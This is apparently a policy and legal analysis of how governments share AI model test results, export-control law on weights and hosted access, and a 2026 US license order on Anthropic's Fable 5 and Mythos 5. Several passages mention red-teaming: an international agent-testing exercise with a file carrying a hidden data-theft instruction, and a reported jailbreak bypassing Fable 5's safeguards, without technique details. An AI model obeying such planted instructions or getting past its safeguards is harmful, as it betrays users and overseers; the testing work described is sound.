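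The comparison with American models is more relevant to onward sharing than the results for Kimi K3. The institutes tested the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. Unlike in 2024, they do not say which institute ran which test. Both may have had such versions of all these models, or one may have tested some of them and passed the scores to the other, with or without asking the developer each time. A joint report with pooled results could therefore involve a lot of onward sharing that outsiders can't see.

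Other governments have had to rely mostly on what AISI publishes. After AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, Britain's technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn "some of the lessons from what AISI is doing" (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). She promised them a best-practice guide, to be published in July.

### The International Network's exercises

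The International Network ran larger joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. India is not a member. The United States is a member but is not listed as a participant in the second and third tests.

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

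The same nine institutes ran the third exercise, which tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. One half, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes put together 156 tasks, such as finding a fake passport or reading a file with a hidden instruction to steal data. They translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

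Singapore ran the main tests on two models and sent the results to the other institutes, where speakers of each language judged whether the model had behaved safely. The larger model, Model A, passed 46% of the tests on average, and the smaller Model B passed 23%. Two other models graded the results too, but they disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The institutes therefore had a good reason to send transcripts abroad, because Singapore could run a test in Telugu or Kiswahili but needed other people to judge the answers reliably.

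Britain led the other half, on hacking, and the EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Two models, E and F, solved roughly 68% and 57% of the tasks in an easier set of challenges, but only about 10% and 8% in a harder one. The institutes then changed the settings to see how scores changed. When they raised the setting that controls how random a model's replies are from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on the easier set fell by about 39%. Institutes with parallel access to the same model can therefore get very different scores unless they agree on settings first.

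In Singapore's work, one institute ran a model and eight others received the model's outputs, which is literally onward sharing. But the models were almost certainly ones that anyone could use. Seah and colleagues identify them only by letter, and say that Model B had open weights and Model A did not. Korea's institute ran its own additional tests on Model A, and nothing suggests that a developer had provided a special version. France used a model hosted on its own computers for a variation of the test.

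The exercises show that nine governments can share prompts, transcripts and scores without much trouble when no developer has a secret to protect, but are weak evidence about unreleased models. The institutes mainly aimed to improve testing methods, and they left the models' names out of the published report even though they had little reason to treat the models as secret.

### The European Union's power to demand access

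Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's agreement. It can do this to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information it has already requested is not enough. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can request access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, ask for source code, and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

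These powers became enforceable on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). European Commission guidance calls technical discussions with developers the "first tool of choice", and the office has moved step by step. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes how the office sent developers its first formal requests on August 24, asking for information, not access.

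After a series of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the EU could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was facing criticism by October over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). By early December, there was still no public sign that the office had formally demanded access to a model.

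Even if the AI Office uses the power and finds something serious, Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect the confidential information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. This also covers outside experts, such as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, who is a professor at Oxford, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A scientist based in Britain can therefore help the EU test models, but can't share a developer's confidential information with AISI.

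The fifth paragraph of Article 78 makes an exception for foreign governments. The Commission may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" if it has a confidentiality arrangement with them that gives adequate protection. The exchange must also be necessary and comply with the relevant international and trade agreements. On paper, this exception allows more sharing than anything in NIST's standard contracts, because it does not mention the developer's consent.

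The main national institutes, however, are not regulators. AISI has no power to regulate AI companies, and CAISI belongs to a standards agency. The Commission might read "regulatory authorities" broadly, or a government might name a regulator to receive the information on its institute's behalf, but a developer could challenge either approach. International bodies fit the wording even less well, since they aren't authorities of any one country. These include the body for monitoring AI safety that Finland and Norway have proposed with the EU's support.

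The Commission has more freedom with its own conclusions. It could probably share or publish a statement that a model can carry out a certain kind of attack, because the statement need not reveal the developer's secrets. But Article 78 also protects investigations and public security, so the Commission might withhold even that statement while a case was open.

Sharing in the other direction raises a different problem. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on cooperation between the EU AI Office and AISI, points out that AISI handles companies' proprietary information while the AI Office is a regulator. If AISI passed on what a developer had told it voluntarily, the AI Office might use that information to investigate or fine the developer.

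## When giving a foreigner access to a model counts as an export

Under export law, an American developer may need a license from the US government before it lets a foreign institute test its model, even if no agreement prevents the test. The same law can also restrict what the institute later passes on to others. But officials wrote the rules for goods, documents and code that one person hands to another, and a tester who uses a hosted model receives none of these. Lawyers disagree about whether that use is an export.

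### The definitions

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian items with possible military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. A transfer needs a license only if it is an export, or something the rules treat like one, and a rule requires a license for that item, destination or user. Many of these requirements come from the Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive item a control number. Most other American items are still subject to the EAR, under the label EAR99, but companies can usually send them to friendly countries without a license.

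The table gives the main terms, mostly from BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

| Term | Meaning in the EAR | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export (734.13) | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner | A developer sends a file of weights to London |
| Deemed export (734.13) | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence | An engineer in California shows unpublished training code to a visiting French researcher |
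| Reexport (734.14) | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | A British institute sends the weights on to Tokyo |
| Deemed reexport (734.14) | Releasing technology or source code in a foreign country to a national of a third country | The British institute shows the code to a Kenyan employee in London |
| Release (734.15) | Letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging either in speech or writing | A developer explains on a call how it trained its filters |
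| Technology (772.1) | Information necessary to develop, produce or use an item | A description of a model's architecture |

A foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected person. The term also covers foreign governments and international organizations, so a testing agency set up by treaty would be a foreign person even if it had an office in New York.

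A release can happen without anyone handing over a file. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways to make a deemed export. The University of Pittsburgh's guide for researchers, *EXPORT (EAR 734.2(B)(1) AND ITAR 120.17)*, lists formulas, diagrams, manuals, training and consulting as technology. However, a demonstration may reveal no technology if it shows only what a product can do, not how it works.

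Sending software abroad is an export, whether it is source code (the text that programmers write) or object code (the version that computers run). Only source code counts for deemed exports, so a company can give a foreign visitor in California a program in object code without making a deemed export.

American items remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. A British institute that received weights from an American developer would have to check US rules before sending them to Japan or giving them to another British body (an "in-country transfer" under the EAR), even if the developer consented.

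### Published work and open research

The EAR do not apply to most published information, meaning information available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", such as a report posted on an open website. Under section 734.7, a manuscript also counts as published if its authors send it to foreign co-authors or reviewers with the intention of publishing it. Export law therefore probably left the American and British institutes free to exchange drafts of their public reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

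The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might use this exclusion for its models because the public had wide access to them. That looks doubtful, because anyone could pay to use Fable 5 but Anthropic never let the public copy the model itself. The exclusion fits a model with openly published weights much better.

Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish. The research must be of a kind whose results are ordinarily published and shared in the field, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may review the draft only to check that it does not accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied, or to protect patents. The 30-day review in NIST's consortium contract could meet that condition,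 but a developer's right to block publication would not.

The exclusion covers the results of research but not the information supplied for it. If a developer gives a university its secret training methods for a study, those methods stay subject to the EAR even if the study is public. Once an institute decides to keep a finding restricted, any technology in that finding becomes subject to the EAR. This matters more now that CAISI has stopped publishing its research.

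A smaller exclusion covers unlisted technology that people share while developing a standard they intend to publish. The EAR's definition of a standard includes guidelines for common and repeated use, so the International Network's guides to good testing practice might qualify. The exclusion would help mainly with participants from countries or organizations that BIS restricts, since unlisted technology can usually be shared with other participants anyway.

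### The rise and repeal of the weight control

On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS (2025) published what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created the first export control on model weights, under control number 4E091. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. The E in the control number means that BIS classified these weights as technology.

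Some national institutes would have been able to receive weights fairly easily. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the copy of the rule in the AGORA database of AI laws, includes a license exception for organizations headquartered in a short list of countries, provided they stored the weights in a facility that met certain security standards. The list included Britain but not Switzerland, where many UN agencies have their headquarters.

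The rule also applied to weights that a developer produced abroad in a data center with controlled American chips. A covered model would have stayed under the control even after someone trained it further or compressed it.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, and its head, Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But BIS can't repeal a regulation by press release. It sent a repeal to the White House budget office in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

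By that May, a year after the announcement, 4E091 was still in the regulations. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it were not. The government has five years to bring an export case, and the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to assess their legal risk from exports they had made since the announcement.

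BIS formally repealed 4E091 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) confirms the removal. BIS had not replaced 4E091 by early December.

A model's weights could still fit some other entry on the control list, but they are most likely EAR99. If so, a developer could send them to a British institute without a license. BIS can change this for one company at any time by sending an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on a named transaction without public rulemaking.

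The repeal also removed BIS's only formal classification of weights as technology. Someone could now argue that weights are software, and more like object code than source code because people cannot read them. On that view, even handing weights to a foreign employee in California would not be a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review and law professor Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) both treat weights as technology. This seems the better reading, because weights are the information needed to run the model.

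### The argument that hosted access is an export

In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (see "A license order aimed at one company's models"). A later letter exempted certain organizations and their foreign employees from the requirement, "including deemed exports and reexports" (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). That wording suggests that Commerce thinks letting someone use a model can be a deemed export.

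1. The model is technology that is subject to the EAR.
2. When a foreign person uses the model, the developer releases that technology to them or, if they are abroad, sends it out of the United States.
3. BIS requires a license to export that technology to the person's country.
4. The developer therefore needs a license before it lets the person use the model.

The premise that the model is technology is fairly safe, at least for the weights. BIS can impose the license requirement by sending a letter. Most of the dispute is about whether letting someone use a model transfers it to them.

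One objection to treating access as an export is that users never receive the model. They send a prompt to the developer's servers and get back an answer. According to the Harvard Law Review, they do not see the weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to say what the developer has revealed.

BIS's own past opinions support this objection, because a hosted model looks much like hosted software. In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It also took the view that a company could host software on an American server for foreign users without exporting it, as long as the users could not download the software or otherwise receive any code, license key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes these opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing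 Capabilities* (2026).

BIS also wrote in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A user who might extract something from a model has at most potential access. Sharing object code with a foreign person inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Sending object code abroad is still an export.

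One possible reply from defenders of the order concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model a very large number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can produce a rough copy, Commerce could argue that giving people access to the answers amounts to releasing the model.

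This reply is somewhat persuasive for a company that sends millions of questions, but much less so for an institute that runs a few thousand test tasks. A distilled model also imitates the original's behavior without containing its weights. Harvard Law Review argues that the chance of distillation should not make ordinary use of a model a release, just as the chance of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a release.

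Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers are technology under the EAR, which control information necessary to develop or use certain listed items. A model's instructions for building one of those items might qualify. On this theory, nobody has to show that the user received the model, because the user plainly receives the answer.

But this theory covers only particular answers. A French user who asks Fable 5 for help with a cover letter receives nothing on the control list. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that the model's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers. Many dangerous answers also repeat what is already in books or on the internet, and the EAR does not cover published information.

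Commerce could also compare a login to a software key. Under section 734.19, a key that lets someone use a piece of software needs the same license as the software. BIS added this rule in December 2024, but in older opinions on hosted software it had already treated a license key as something the foreign user must not receive. It is unclear whether an account password is such a key. The comparison seems weak if the user never gets a copy of the software to unlock, but treating a login as a key would cover hosted models without anyone having to show that a prompt reveals the weights.

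For ordinary use of a released model, the objections look stronger than the replies, but an institute's access can differ in ways that help the government's case. Testers who use a version without safeguards ask it for the answers that could be controlled technology. White-box access, which exposes the model's inner workings, looks much more like a release under export law than chatting does. A foreign institute that can only chat with the model therefore has a better claim to be outside export law than one with the access it needs for thorough tests.

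There is also a policy argument for controlling hosted access, since Reddie notes that the most serious risks of advanced AI come from using a model rather than possessing it. A foreign hacker who can use a model doesn't need a copy. That is a good reason to write a new rule, but it isn't evidence that the EAR already covers hosted access. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, for example, explicitly cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute.

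### Congress and the remote use of chips

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, which would extend BIS's authority to foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Export controls had not traditionally applied when foreigners used American software over the internet, and Rozenshtein writes that this is why the House felt the bill was necessary.

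For hosted models, the bill could largely end the dispute about what a user receives, because BIS could regulate the access itself and would no longer have to show that a prompt reveals the weights. The bill would not by itself require a license to use any particular model. Because 4E091 is gone, BIS would still have to put models on the control list or send a letter.

Opponents of the June order can cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this authority now. The evidence is only moderately strong, since legislators sometimes pass bills to clarify a power that an agency already claims. The Senate would also have to pass the bill, which seems not to have been enacted by November. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that, until the new November rule, export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to countries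 that could not buy the equipment.

The November rule that repealed 4E091 closes part of that gap for chips. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries. Exporters of such chips now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China.

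Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

None of this requires a license for a British tester to send prompts to an American model. BIS (2026) says the rule addresses remote access to chips and servers. BIS controlled the hardware's end use and did not declare that every remote user receives an export, which if anything supports the older view of hosted services. But the rule shows that BIS can write rules that take remote access into account without waiting for Congress.

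The rule could affect institutes that run models on their own computers. It requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore and some other countries, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Singapore's institute, which has tested an open-weight model for the International Network, would not need a license to download one, but a supplier might need a license to sell the institute advanced chips.

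### How the law treats the five transfers

The table applies the rules as they stood in early December 2026 to the five kinds of transfer described at the start. It assumes that the weights are EAR99, that BIS has not sent a letter about the model, and that no recipient comes from an embargoed country or is on a US restricted list.

| Transfer from the United States | To a UK institute | To an international body with staff of many nationalities |
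|---|---|---|
| Weights | Export, probably without a license | Export to the host country, and deemed reexports to staff from third countries; probably no license |
| Hosted access to a released model | Probably not an export | Probably not an export |
| Hosted access to an unreleased or safeguard-reduced version | Probably not an export in itself, but dangerous answers or deep access could release technology | The same, with a further check on the nationality of anyone who sees controlled technology |
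| Test materials | Usually no license, unless they contain listed technology or code | The same, with the nationality check |
| Written results | Scores are outside the EAR, but detailed methods could need a license | The same, with the nationality check |

Sending weights abroad is the clearest export of the five, but it probably needs no license. Developers' reluctance and testing agreements do far more to keep weights in the United States than the control list does. BIS could still require a license by sending an is-informed letter, and the June letter shows that it is also willing to use one for hosted access.

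A model's release date makes little difference to whether access to it counts as an export, because prompting the model reveals no more of its weights before release than after. Early access is sensitive mostly for other reasons, such as what rivals could learn.

Sharing material onward from Britain is more complicated because much of it may be British. If AISI's own staff write a report in London, American law applies to it only if the report contains enough controlled American technology. The threshold is 25% of the report's value for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily restricted countries. American technology that could go to the destination without a license does not count toward the total.

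Before relying on these thresholds for technology, AISI would have to send BIS a one-time report and wait 30 days for objections. It would also have to estimate the fair market price of a government test report, even though such reports aren't sold. Most British findings about an American model are probably outside the EAR, because they contain little or no controlled technology. Model answers sent from US servers are a harder case, and AISI might need to treat a dangerous transcript as an American item.

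### Staff from third countries

An international body that holds controlled technology has to consider each employee's nationality. For example, a testing agency in Geneva with a US license to receive a controlled technical report on a model would have to consider whether its employees are from Switzerland, Japan, Kenya or China, even if they all work in Geneva.

Showing the report to the Swiss employee is not a deemed reexport, because the release takes place in that person's own country. The other three employees come from third countries, so the agency needs either an exclusion under section 734.20 or further permission for each of them.

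One exclusion applies if the United States would allow the same technology to go to the employee's country without a license, so most staff can see EAR99 material. The exclusion does not cover technology that needs a license for every country, which is how the June order treated Anthropic's models.

The agency can share the report with the Japanese employee under an exclusion for nationals of Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes Britain, Japan and most of the European Union. The person must be a permanent and regular employee and hold citizenship only from countries on the list. The release must take place in one of those countries or the United States. Switzerland is on the list, so the Japanese employee may read the report in Geneva.

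Kenya and Singapore are not on the list, although both belong to the International Network. The agency may still show the report to the Kenyan employee if it has effective procedures against diversion and meets one of several further conditions. A security clearance from the Swiss government would satisfy one of these. Without a clearance, the agency can screen the employee for contacts with arms-embargoed countries, have them sign a nondisclosure agreement, and keep records that BIS may inspect.

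The same route is open in principle to the Chinese employee, since the EAR do not treat nationality alone as a bar. But BIS presumes a risk of diversion if the employee has substantive contacts with an embargoed country, such as regular travel there, a home there, or continuing contact with its nationals. Someone who visits family in Shanghai every summer could easily have such contacts. The agency would then need to persuade BIS otherwise or keep the report from that person.

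Temporary status may be a bigger obstacle than nationality. A permanent and regular employee must normally work for the organization for at least a year. Long-term contract staff can qualify, but only if they work full time and exclusively for the organization, under its direction. International bodies often borrow experts from governments. An official who comes from Tokyo for six months would not meet this definition, even though Japan is on the A:5 list. An official who stays for two years but still does some work for a ministry at home would not meet it either.

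A British institute has fewer of these problems because many of its staff are British and its foreign staff can often use the same exclusions. It also has a route under an arrangement between the US and British governments on how British organizations handle defense technology. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands have similar routes, but section 734.20 has none for international organizations.

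These exclusions apply only if the institution has permission to receive the technology. If a report requires a license and the agency has none, its staff cannot read it, even if they have been screened. A license may also restrict who can see the material. The June follow-up letter named the approved organizations and included their foreign employees, which is simpler for an institution than applying the exclusions person by person.

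### When a test result needs a license

Most written results from a model test should need no license, because the EAR generally covers information only if it is "technology". A reader cannot learn how to develop, produce or use anything from a statement that a model solved 36% of a set of hacking tasks. The same is true of a judgment, however alarming, that the model gives serious help with a biological attack.

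A report can contain controlled technology if it explains how to make a controlled item. The control list covers certain pathogens and the technology for producing them. A biology report that reproduces a model's detailed laboratory instructions could therefore contain controlled technology, while a summary that only grades those instructions would not. Technology for producing weapons-grade nuclear material is usually outside the EAR because the Energy Department controls it under separate rules.

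Hacking results are probably the most common hard case. The control list has an entry for technology used to develop intrusion software, which defeats a computer's defenses. If a model finds a new way into a system during a test, a transcript of the working attack might fall under this entry. The entry excludes information that people exchange to get a vulnerability fixed. Sending the transcript to the maker of the vulnerable software should therefore be allowed, but sending it to a foreign institute that only wants to compare models may not be.

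Reports can also reveal the technology behind the model being tested. If testers work out the architecture of an unreleased model, their description may be information necessary to develop a similar one. That description would most likely be classified as EAR99 today, so an institute in a friendly country could receive it without a license. The contract with the developer would be a much bigger obstacle to sharing it.

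A plan to publish can exempt some of these results from export controls, but usually not the most dangerous parts. If an institute intends to publish its whole report and nobody has restricted it, the research exclusion may cover the draft. If the institute moves the attack methods from the public version to a confidential annex, the exclusion doesn't cover the annex. The institute could then share the main report freely with a foreign institute, but might need a license to share the annex, which contains the details needed to reproduce the attack.

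## A license order aimed at one company's models

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export law for the first time to cut off access to an AI model. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring the company to get a license before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter made no exception for allied governments, so it covered foreign institutes testing the models as well as ordinary customers. Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

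### How an is-informed letter works

Unlike most export controls, an is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it, and it takes effect immediately. BIS had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally signed the letter to Anthropic.

The penalties make it risky to ignore a letter and argue later. Under the U.S. Code (2021), anyone who willfully violates an export order can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years. Commerce can also impose a civil fine of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation, and can ban the company from exporting controlled items. If every foreign customer's use of a model counted as a separate violation, the fines could be very large.

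A company that objects can apply for a license, appeal or sue, but none of these is quick. It can usually appeal to the head of BIS under part 756 of the EAR, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime, and an appeal looks unpromising when that official's superior signed the letter. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, so a lawsuit would have to rely mainly on claims that the agency violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers. Those claims are harder to win.

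A foreign institute is in an even weaker position because it depends on the developer to apply for a license on its behalf. It may not find out whether the developer has applied, because Commerce must keep license applications and decisions confidential unless the secretary finds that releasing them is in the national interest.

### From shutdown to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program.

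Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order followed within about a day (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company, until further notice, to have a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

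On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of organizations and their foreign employees. It did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). All the organizations on the list were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

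Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30 (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026; Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
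|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Anyone | Selected partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | Approved US organizations and their foreign staff |
| From July 1 | Customers worldwide | Approved US organizations, with foreign partners to follow |

Reports conflict on whether users had to meet new conditions when Fable 5 returned. SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* attributes the model's return to "the introduction of a nationality-verification regime" but cites no source. Anthropic announced that the model would be available to "users globally" and mentioned no such checks. SC Media UK's claim is probably wrong, since a company has little reason to check nationality once foreigners no longer need a license.

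Commerce dropped the license requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list includes earlier access for "designated government partners" to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Anthropic made all of these promises to the US government, and the list does not mention foreign institutes.

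### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick gave no specific reason for the order in his letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's position, which Rozenshtein reports. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, which he compared to making a cyberweapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

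Anthropic disputed how serious the finding was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading developers.

Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere, including from models the government did not restrict.

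These results come from Anthropic, however, which had an obvious interest in them. The best outside check came from CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and an improved version and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That supports Anthropic's general claim about its safeguards but does not show how dangerous the particular bypass was. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

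Politics may also have influenced the June order. Anthropic had wanted to restrict how the military could use its models, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk in March. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed Commerce's order. Rasser thinks a neutral observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his criticism of the process doesn't depend on that suspicion.

### The two authorities Commerce cited

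Commerce relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Both allow BIS to inform a company that it needs a license, but neither easily fits an order that applied worldwide.

Under paragraph (b) of Section 744.22, BIS can require a license for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services, such as Russia's GRU. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with a few heavily sanctioned countries.

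The government's best argument is that a Russian GRU officer could hide their identity by opening an account through a company in London or Toronto. The rule covers this kind of diversion as well as direct sales. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". It is also hard to see how a ban on every foreign user is a control on "specific exports", or how giving AISI a login would create an unacceptable risk of helping the GRU.

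The section's other terms are poorly suited to friendly testers. BIS reviews license applications under the section with a presumption of denial. That makes sense when the recipient is a Russian spy agency, but an application to let AISI test Fable 5 would have faced the same presumption if BIS had applied the section as written. The section's only license exception covers use by the US government, not by allied governments.

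Section 4817 fits better in one respect, because it isn't limited to particular countries. It covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and it mentions interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". On its own, that phrase describes the June letter well.

However, the controls apply only to technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process. Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires that process to include a notice and comment period and to consider how far other countries have developed the technology. BIS asked for comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but there is no public sign that it identified hosted models like Fable 5 through this process. The statute allows interim controls only on technology "identified pursuant to" the process, which counts against any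 argument by Commerce that "interim" means it may act before the process ends.

Even for identified technology, Commerce must consider which countries already face US export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. The order treated Britain and Russia alike, so Commerce seems to have considered neither factor.

The letter was also based on the assumption that using a hosted model can be an export, which is doubtful for ordinary use. To defend the order, Commerce therefore needed to win at least two arguments, one about what counts as an export and another about whether either authority could support a worldwide ban.

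On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions, listed in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency process, what evidence showed a military-intelligence risk, what criteria Commerce would use to lift the order, and whether other publicly available models had the same capability.

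### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The first legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

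Legion's main claim was that the order exceeded the government's legal powers, including those in the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Plaintiffs can still bring this kind of claim despite the exemption from ordinary court review. Legion also invoked a protection for "informational materials", according to Harvard Law Review. Section 4817 gives that argument some support because it forbids controls on technology that the protection covers, but it is far from obvious that the protection extends to a hosted model.

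No court decided either point. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. BIS could therefore send a similar letter, and the developer would have no precedent to rely on. A future suit could easily end the same way, because the government can lift an order before a judge rules on it.

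### What happened to AISI's access

AISI had access to both models before their release. A British minister told the House of Lords on June 16 that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" with that access, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic also lists AISI among the groups that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

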